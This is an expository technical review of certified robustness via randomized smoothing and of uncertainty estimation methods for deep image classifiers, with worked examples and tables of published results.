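# Uncertainty estimation in deep neural networks and the certified robustness of smoothed classifiers

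## Smoothed classifiers and the certified radius

Uncertainty estimation and certified robustness are two lines of research on when to rely on a deep neural network's output. Uncertainty estimation gives each prediction a number that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. Certified robustness provides a proof that no sufficiently small change to a given input can alter the prediction. Randomized smoothing, the main method for certifying large networks, relies on how often a network returns the same label for randomly perturbed copies of an input, a quantity much like a confidence score. This resemblance has led several groups to try combining the two fields, though what they could achieve depends on how the smoothing certificate works.

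### Attacks, defences and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier fail. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, call x' an adversarial example for x when it lies within some small distance of x but the classifier labels it differently. In one common example, imperceptible noise changes a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon". In another, stickers on a stop sign mislead a network but not human drivers. Smoothing with Gaussian noise uses the l2 norm as its measure of distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. Pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

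The best-known defence is adversarial training, which often helps by adding adversarial examples to the training set as the network learns. But as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, it can show only that a particular attack found no adversarial examples, and stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind. A certified defence guarantees robustness to every perturbation up to a stated size. Before smoothing, proving such a guarantee required reasoning about the network's internals. Exact solvers had handled networks of at most about 100,000 activations, and the faster approximate methods had not scaled to ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the proof does not depend on the network's size.

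### The theorem

Take an ordinary network f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an input x, the label that f returns most often when Gaussian noise is added to x:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Each pixel value receives its own independent draw with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Write p_A for the top-class probability, the chance that f returns the winning label on a noisy copy, and p_B for the same probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its label at every point closer to x than

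R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

in l2 distance. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. R is the certified radius. It grows with the noise level and with the lopsidedness of the vote, and the theorem holds for any f whatever.

The noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbations it guards against, so it masks them. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical l2 norm of about 97, while certified radii are around 1.

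The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Fix a perturbation δ. All one knows about f is that it returns label A on at least a share p_A of the noise cloud centred on x, and A must keep more than half of the cloud centred on x + δ. So consider every base classifier consistent with p_A and look for the one on which A fares worst after the shift. That classifier returns A on the points that become relatively rarest when the cloud moves. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of their densities depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ. The worst case therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label A on the near side: a half-space. (The argument is close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistical testing.) The boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and after the shift A retains a share

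Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which exceeds one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more labels, the same reasoning limits how far the runner-up can rise, to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and the falling share meets the rising one at R.

Earlier guarantees for the same construction, by Lécuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, gave smaller radii from the same probabilities. Cohen and colleagues showed that, when p_A + p_B ≤ 1, their radius R is the largest that can be certified from p_A, p_B and σ alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with exactly these probabilities has a smoothed version that changes its label. Certifying a larger radius requires a base classifier that favours the top class more strongly under noise, a higher noise level at which the class probabilities hold up, or some further fact about f. An uncertainty estimate can therefore increase R only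 if it provides one of these.

The radius R is tight for the worst-case f, but a real network may well keep its label far beyond R. The certified radius is guaranteed to equal the true distance to the boundary only for a linear classifier.

Levine et al. and Salman et al. soon published a more general result. If a function h takes values between 0 and 1, then Φ⁻¹ of its average over the noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. Cohen's theorem follows when h is 1 where the base classifier predicts a given label and 0 elsewhere. The general result also applies when h gives scores instead of votes.

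### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it from samples. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which most later work keeps, runs as follows:

1. Draw a small pilot sample of noisy copies, typically 100, run f on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger sample, typically 100,000, and count how often f returns the candidate. A fresh sample avoids the bias of counting the same draws that singled the label out.
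3. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A with the Clopper–Pearson method. The bound is the smallest p at which a count this high would still have a probability above α, the permitted error rate, usually 0.001.
4. Set p_B to 1 minus that bound. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula shrinks to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
5. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label and R. Otherwise abstain, that is, give no label.

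For each input, the probability that the procedure returns too large a radius is at most α. This probability is over the noise draws only. If the radius is valid, the guarantee holds with certainty for any perturbation within it that an attacker chooses.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and f returns the candidate on roughly 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies. The lower bound on p_A is then about 0.99, and R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. A lower bound of 0.9 would give R ≈ 0.32, and a lower bound of 0.6 would give R ≈ 0.06.

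If all 100,000 samples agree, the bound is still below 1, because a slightly smaller p_A could have produced the same count. The bound is α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, which gives an R of about 0.95. No input can have a larger certified radius at this noise level and sample size, even if f returns the same label everywhere. With 10,000 samples, the maximum falls to about 0.80. Plots of certified radii therefore tend to end in a sharp drop. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary in this region, since every value of p_A above α^(1/n) stays inside the interval whatever the count. The paper's randomized version of the bound corrects this and moves the drop to a larger radius.

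The shortcut in step 4 can make the procedure abstain when the full theorem would certify a radius. Suppose f returns the winning label 45% of the time and no other label more than 5%. At σ = 0.25, the full theorem would certify a radius of about 0.19, but the shortcut allows for a single rival label with the remaining 55%, so the procedure abstains. The shortcut and the full theorem differ little on lopsided votes, which give the large radii.

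To predict a label without certifying a radius, Cohen and colleagues use a test that takes less computation and returns the leading label only if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The test abstains when the vote is too close to settle with the number of samples drawn. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the label of g, but can push the vote so close to even that the test abstains most of the time.

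This sampling is slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics card, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that 50,000 such images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Voráček considers much of this sampling wasteful, because ten samples can be enough to show that an input will not reach the radius of interest. He proposes confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid after every draw, so that sampling can stop early. *RRISE* explores whether a trained estimator can replace most of the sampling for new inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling with calculations on a local linear approximation of the network, with a claimed speedup of nearly ten times.

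### A base classifier that can stand the noise

The usual yardstick is certified accuracy at radius r: the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, without abstaining, with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is close to ordinary accuracy. The average certified radius, or ACR, condenses the whole curve into one number,

ACR = (1/N) Σ R(xᵢ) · 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

the mean radius over N test inputs with true labels yᵢ, where a misclassified input counts as zero. Since a few inputs with very large radii can lift the mean, ACR is a contested summary.

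The theorem holds for any f, but a network trained only on clean images gets poor results from it. In high dimensions, almost all noisy copies of an image lie far from the original, so the noisy images used in certification hardly overlap with the clean ones the network was trained on. The remedy is noise-augmented training, which adds Gaussian noise of the same σ to the training images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports the effect of such training for a related method that uses Laplace noise and l1 distance (the sum of absolute changes). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy at l1 radius 0.5 was 10.6% without noise-augmented training, about the same as guessing, and 55.7% with it.

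Another way is to remove the noise before the image reaches the classifier. The denoiser and classifier together then count as f, and the theorem applies unchanged. Salman and colleagues (2020) trained special denoisers for this. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used ready-made diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove Gaussian noise step by step. Each step t corresponds to a noise level through σ² = (1 − a_t)/a_t, where a_t is a constant of the model's noise schedule. The method finds the step that matches the smoothing σ, rescales the noisy image by √a_t, denoises it and passes the result to an off-the-shelf classifier. Denoising in a single step worked better than the usual many small steps. Carlini and colleagues suspect that repeated steps only destroy information, because each adds fresh noise and the denoiser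 then determines how the picture is filled in.

Without retraining, this gave a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, fourteen points above the best earlier result. At radius 3 it gave 13.1%, below the 23.4% that specially trained classifiers had reached. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, argue that this is because denoised images are very different from the classifier's training data at high noise levels. The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. They use gradient steps to alter noise samples so that the classifier fails, then fine-tune it on those samples.

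### The noise level as a trade-off

Since R is proportional to σ, turning up the noise looks like an easy gain. It also hides the content of the picture, and p_A falls. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, ran the off-the-shelf models of Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels, with 10,000 samples per input and α = 0.001. Certified accuracy, in per cent, came out as follows:

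| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros in the table reflect the limit that the sample size puts on the certified radius. With 10,000 samples, no radius above about 0.80 can be certified at σ = 0.25, and none above about 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Going from the lowest noise level to the highest reduces accuracy on clean images by almost 39 points and yields large certified radii for only a small fraction of inputs. No single σ is best across the table, which is why Sun and colleagues, among others, choose the noise level separately for each input.

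### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives published l2 certified accuracies in per cent. The reported α is 0.001 for every result except those from Carlini and colleagues, who follow Cohen's procedure but do not restate α.

| Data | Source | Classifier | Images | Samples | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-110 | all 10,000 | 100,000 | 43.0 | 22.0 | – |
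| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | ViT-B/16 | all 10,000 | 100,000 | 65.5 | 35.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 500 | 10,000 | 62.8 | 46.6 | – |
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 500 | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and colleagues | BEiT large | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base | 100 | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 40 |

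Each entry is the best result over several noise levels, so a single classifier may not achieve every figure in a row. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim a new state of the art, but on CIFAR-10 this holds only from radius 0.75 upwards. At radius 0.25 they report 69.6%, while Carlini and colleagues reached 79.3% with a larger, pretrained classifier. At radius 1.0 they lead Carlini's published figure by eleven points. However, when they ran Carlini's fine-tuning recipe on the same ResNet-110 as their own method, it reached 42.8%, seven points above the published figure, so the new training accounts for about four points of the lead. On ImageNet they tested a hundred images, and a score of 74% on that sample has a margin of error of almost nine points either way.

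Reruns can also score lower than the published results. Sun and colleagues got 57.0% at radius 0.5 from off-the-shelf models, while Carlini and colleagues had published 63.0% for the same models. Sun and colleagues used a smaller sample, but this raises the share of votes needed for that radius only from about 97.9% to about 98.2%, which hardly explains a six-point gap. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence, and comparisons within one paper deserve more weight.

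Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each pixel its own noise level and report relative improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. Some of their comparisons use the volume of the certified region, which depends on the geometric mean of the pixels' noise levels, whereas the l2 radius depends on the smallest noise level. A region can therefore have a large volume even if an attacker can leave it with a small perturbation in one direction.

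Smoothing now appears to certify somewhat over 60% of CIFAR-10 images and 70% or slightly more of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, and between a third and a half of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0.

### What a certificate leaves out

These radii are small when translated into other kinds of change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) work out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* how far a guarantee in one norm carries over to another. By their formula, if an attacker can alter every value of a CIFAR-10 image at once, an l2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of only up to about 2.3 of the 255 grey levels per value. For an ImageNet image, the limit is a third of one level. Rotations and shifts can look harmless but have a large l2 size, and they usually fall outside the guarantee.

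Cullen and colleagues add that a published radius can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and they worry that users who see the word "guarantee" will drop other precautions. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, but answer that the false sense of safety may do more harm than the protection does good. This is a guess about users, and they offer no measurements to support it.

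Their main objection is harder to dismiss because it follows from the definition of a certificate. A certificate establishes that the label is constant near the input, but not that the label is right or that the input was clean. An image that an attacker has already altered can therefore be certified with the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a useless classifier that returns one fixed label with probability 0.75 on every input and therefore certifies every input. On a benchmark, certified accuracy screens out such cases by checking each label against the true one. In deployment there is no true label to check against, and a base classifier that is consistently wrong under noise gets as large a radius as one that is consistently right.

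## How the uncertainty of a neural network is estimated

Uncertainty estimation assesses how likely the label is to be wrong, which a certificate does not. The estimates that need the least computation use the output of one network. Those that need more compare the outputs of several networks, or of several versions of the same network.

### Scores from one network

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per label, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K of K labels into positive numbers that sum to 1:

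p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three common uncertainty scores need nothing more than these numbers. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest softmax probability in 2017 as a baseline for detecting both errors and out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind absent from the training data. The margin is the gap between the highest probability and the next one. The entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

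is 0 when one label has all the probability and ln K when all labels have the same. A low highest probability, a small margin or a high entropy signals uncertainty.

The scores can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose that, out of ten labels, a network gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to three labels for a blurred photograph of a cat, and almost nothing to the rest. For a photograph of a crowded street, it gives 0.4 to one label and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the remaining nine. The street is more uncertain by highest probability (0.4 against 0.5) and by entropy (1.99 against 0.94). The cat is more uncertain by margin (0.1 against 0.33), because its top two labels have similar probabilities.

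The highest softmax probability differs from the top-class probability p_A of randomized smoothing, though the two look similar. The softmax probability comes from one pass over one input, while p_A is the share of many noisy copies of the input that the network assigns to the most common label. If the network gives the same label a softmax probability of only 0.55 on every noisy copy, every copy is assigned that label, so p_A is 1.

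### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence p, a share p is correct. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure how far a network falls short, they sort n test predictions into M bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin B_m with its average confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the weighted mean of the gaps:

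ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, while LeNet, a small, older network, had 4.9%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far above its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues trace this overconfidence to the training loss. Networks learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p_y over the training set, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true label. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce this loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1, and a large network has the capacity to do so. Late in the training of one ResNet, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on test images got worse. Greater depth and width, weaker weight decay (a penalty on large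 weights) and batch normalization (a rescaling of the signals between layers) were all associated with poorer calibration, though Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of them causes it.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax:

confidence = max_k [exp(z_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)]

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature below 1 makes them sharper. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. The order of the labels stays the same, so the prediction and accuracy do not change. Fitting T means minimising the negative log-likelihood on validation data, which takes a fraction of a second.

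This reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, and a 152-layer ResNet's ECE from 5.5% to 1.9% on ImageNet. A more flexible correction, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix, overfitted the validation data and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%.

How well temperature scaling works depends on the data used to choose the temperature. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) describes brain-scan classifiers trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the true label slightly below 1. These networks were under-confident, and the fitted temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68. Scaling reduced the ECE in eight of nine runs, in one case from 0.062 to 0.031. However, the negative log-likelihood on the test set stayed the same or rose slightly, because the networks were 98–99% accurate on the validation scans and the temperature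 made them too confident on the harder test scans. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the test data became less similar to the training data.

Overconfidence also varies with the type of network. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are better calibrated than convolutional networks such as ResNets. It also notes that the usual calibration methods assume each image has one correct label, which is a poor assumption when annotators disagree.

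### Calibration, error ranking and out-of-distribution detection

Calibration, error ranking and out-of-distribution detection are separate properties of an uncertainty score. A classifier that is right on 70% of inputs and always reports a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding errors because they are the same for right and wrong predictions. Error ranking requires higher uncertainty scores for wrong predictions than for right ones, whatever the absolute values. Out-of-distribution detection requires higher scores for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

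Temperature scaling changes calibration but has little effect on how inputs rank by confidence. With two labels, the highest softmax probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. Dividing every gap by the same temperature T keeps the gaps in order, so the ranking does not change. With more labels, T changes how much one logit close to the highest reduces the top probability relative to many distant ones, so some inputs can swap places.

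*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) measured all three abilities on ImageNet with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. For error ranking, the paper used the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). When the classifier rejects its most uncertain inputs first, coverage is the share of inputs it keeps and risk is the error rate among those. The AURC is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. For out-of-distribution detection, the paper used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 50% for a useless score.

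A network with fewer errors tends to have a lower AURC even if its scores rank errors no better. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales AURC so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. The rescaled column below applies this idea to the accuracies and AURC values that Lafage and colleagues published. "Near" test sets resemble ImageNet more closely than "far" ones.

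| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AURC (%) | Rescaled AURC | AUROC, far (%) | AUROC, near (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.173 | 90.75 | 77.96 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 80.67 | 0.01 | 4.99 | 0.172 | 90.44 | 77.72 |
| Ensemble of three | 82.19 | 0.03 | 4.44 | 0.171 | 92.05 | 78.76 |
| Ensemble of three, temperature-scaled | 82.19 | 0.01 | 4.41 | 0.169 | 91.18 | 77.99 |
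| Packed ensemble | 79.23 | 0.01 | 5.48 | 0.171 | 89.84 | 76.38 |
| MIMO | 80.59 | 0.02 | 4.84 | 0.162 | 89.13 | 78.05 |

(The paper labels its ECE values as percentages, but they look like fractions, so 0.03 would mean 3%.)

Temperature scaling reduced the ensemble's calibration error from 0.03 to 0.01, but it barely changed the AURC and made out-of-distribution detection slightly worse. The single transformer was already well calibrated, so scaling could do little to improve its calibration. The ensemble was less well calibrated because averaging the members' predictions raised accuracy by 1.5 points without raising mean confidence. Averaging cannot raise mean confidence, since the highest probability in the averaged prediction is never larger than the average of the members' highest probabilities.

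The ensemble's AURC is more than half a point lower than the single network's, but its value in the rescaled column is almost the same, so most of its apparent gain in error ranking comes from making fewer errors. MIMO, which trains several subnetworks inside one network, ranked errors best by the rescaled value but was the worst at detecting far out-of-distribution inputs. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

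### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A softmax probability near 0.5 can mean that the image is ambiguous or that the network has seen too few images like it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or randomness in the data and would remain even if one knew the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey by Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman, illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She may be sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may put it at 20% but have too little data to trust that estimate.

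One probability vector cannot express this difference, but a collection of them can. Take N models with predictions p₁, …, p_N for the same input, and let p̄ be their average. The standard split is

H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The mean entropy of the individual predictions represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, and represents the epistemic part. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes I as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

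Suppose two models predict class probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its entropy, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, is the total uncertainty. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325, so the aleatoric part is 0.325 and the epistemic part is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both models had predicted (0.5, 0.5), the total would still be 0.693, but all of it would be aleatoric.

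*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) makes a similar split with variances. For each label, the aleatoric part is the mean of p(1 − p) over the models, and the epistemic part is the variance of p between models. In the example, the total of 0.25 divides into an aleatoric part of 0.09 and an epistemic part of 0.16. Both splits need several predictions for the same input, and most of the methods below produce these with an acceptable amount of computation.

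### Methods that average over several networks

Bayesian statistics offers a principle for choosing the models. Instead of one set of weights w, it uses the posterior p(w | D), a probability distribution over all possible weights given the training data D, and averages the predictions over it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it with a limited number of weight settings or a simpler distribution.

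A **deep ensemble** (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) averages the softmax outputs of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights and with a different order of training data. The training runs reach different solutions, which tend to agree on familiar inputs but can disagree on unfamiliar ones. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) concludes that methods exploring several distinct solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of N networks needs N times as much storage and N times as much computation for training and prediction, so studies often keep N small. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), for example, uses three networks.

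**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at test time, so that each pass over the same input uses a different random selection. They showed that averaging the passes can count as approximate Bayesian inference. The method needs only one trained network but many passes per input. Lafage and colleagues used 10 in their tests, *Evidential Transformation Network* used 20, and *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) used 128.

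With dropout at test time, the forward passes share most of their weights, and their predictions tend to agree too much. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports that the method underestimates epistemic uncertainty in practice and that researchers now generally regard ensembles and Laplace methods as better calibrated. Lafage and colleagues tested it on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. It worsened calibration, raising the ECE from 0.51% to 1.52%, and error ranking, raising the AURC from 0.79% to 1.01%. However, it improved the detection of unfamiliar objects, raising the AUROC from 81.3% to 83.2%.

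**The Laplace approximation.** This method starts from a finished network with weights w* and asks how sharply the training loss rises around them. MacKay brought it to neural networks in 1992. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian,

p(w | D) ≈ N(w*, H⁻¹),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (including the weight penalty) at w*. Where the loss rises steeply, the data pin the weights down and the Gaussian is narrow. Where the loss is flat, many weight settings fit about equally well and the Gaussian is wide. Predictions then come from sampling weights from the Gaussian or from a closed-form approximation.

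The method needs no retraining, but the Hessian is very large, with about 625 trillion entries for a network with 25 million weights. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) lists the usual remedies, such as Kronecker factors, which express a large block of the matrix through two small ones. The last-layer form avoids most of the computation by applying the approximation only to the final layer and treating earlier layers as fixed. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Daxberger and colleagues showed in 2021 that this gives calibration close to that of deep ensembles with negligible overhead.

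*Evidential Transformation Network* used Kronecker factors in the Laplace approximation for its CIFAR-10 classifier but had to use a diagonal matrix for ImageNet. A diagonal matrix leaves out every interaction between weights. A Laplace approximation also describes only the region around a single solution. The last-layer form leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract, which may fail on an unfamiliar input.

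In 2019, Maddox and colleagues proposed **stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG)**, which builds the Gaussian over the network's weights from the path they take during training. Training continues for some epochs with a fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a good solution. Snapshots of the weights provide the mean and a simplified covariance matrix. At test time, one draws several sets of weights from this Gaussian and averages their predictions.

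Training with SWAG takes little more computation than one ordinary training run, but each sampled network must process the input separately. Networks with batch normalization also need a pass over training data for each sample to recompute their internal averages. Like the Laplace approximation, SWAG samples weights only near one solution. MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov introduced in 2020, repeats SWAG from several starting points, which removes much of its computational advantage over a deep ensemble.

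### Methods that need one pass

**Dirichlet or evidential networks** output a distribution over probability vectors in a single pass. Sensoy and colleagues introduced evidential deep learning in 2018, and Malinin and Gales published the related prior networks in the same year. For K labels, the network produces K positive numbers α₁, …, α_K, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. With S = Σ α_k, the mean probability of label k is α_k/S, and a larger S means a narrower distribution. A common uncertainty score is K/S.

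With two labels, the distributions with α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50) both have the mean (0.5, 0.5). The first makes every split of probability between the labels equally likely, which represents ignorance, and its uncertainty score is 1. The second is concentrated near an even split, which represents confidence that each label has a probability of about 0.5, and its score is 0.02.

Training data contain labels but not the correct width of the distribution. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2022 proof that models with different epistemic uncertainty can reach the same training loss. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses an evidential method, cites further proofs that the loss is lowest when the distribution collapses to a single point, leaving no epistemic uncertainty. A penalty that rewards width prevents the collapse, but the width then depends on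 the chosen penalty strength.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, that the epistemic uncertainty learned by evidential deep learning does not vanish even with infinite data. They conclude that evidential methods succeed on practical tasks despite their poor uncertainty estimates. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, emphasise that the resulting measures are relative rather than absolute. A higher value may still indicate a less familiar input, so *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* treats the method as a heuristic.

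**Distance-aware networks.** An ordinary classifier can be very confident on an input far from its training data, because its logits are linear in the last layer's features and can keep growing as the features move away. Liu and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch its input. In a network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, this keeps the network from mapping distant inputs to nearly the same features. SNGP also replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with the distance to the training examples. As the variance grows, the softmax probabilities become more even.

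Related methods measure distance more directly. DUQ uses the distance to the centre of each class, and DDU estimates how densely the training data fill the region around an input's features. Both need only a single pass, and Gillis and Trappenberg place them among the best methods for out-of-distribution detection. However, distance-aware methods depend on features in which distance is meaningful, and SNGP requires changes to the architecture and its training, so one cannot simply add it to a trained network. Lafage and colleagues left Gaussian-process methods out of their software library because they are hard to scale to larger models.

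### How the methods compare

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran a broad range of methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over three runs. To test error ranking, they rejected the inputs to which each method assigned the highest total uncertainty and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate. The single network was highly competitive. Some methods beat it, and how they built their ensemble seemed to matter more than how they represented uncertainty. Evidential methods were consistently worse than the single network.

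The results differed for out-of-distribution detection. Hofman and colleagues scored inputs by epistemic uncertainty, using photographs of textures and of plants and animals as the unfamiliar inputs. Deep ensembles and some other methods clearly outperformed the single network, while evidential methods were again among the worst. These results agree with the rescaled figures for the vision transformer, where averaging three networks improved out-of-distribution detection but left error ranking almost unchanged.

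The evidence for ensembles is stronger in the street-scene test by Lafage and colleagues. Averaged over three runs, an ensemble of four networks reduced the AURC from 0.79% to 0.63% and raised the AUROC from 81.3% to 84.0%. The ensemble was worse calibrated than a single network, with an ECE of 1.58% against 0.51%. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation during training. They did not apply temperature scaling in this test.

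An ensemble can also look like a better uncertainty estimator merely because it is a better classifier. Hofman and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which a model repeatedly picks the unlabelled examples to be labelled next. On CIFAR-10, ensembles beat a single network that chose examples by margin, but ensembles that chose at random matched that network, so much of the advantage came from the averaging itself. DUQ and a method with a Bayesian last layer came close to the ensembles with only one network.

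Paplhám and colleagues explain why no ranking of methods holds for every purpose. An ideal score for error ranking is the true probability of a mistake, while an ideal score for out-of-distribution detection is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which compares how common an input is among unfamiliar data and among training data. Because this ratio does not depend on labels, it may be low for an input that is impossible to classify, such as a blurred digit, and high for one that is easy, such as a photograph from a new camera.

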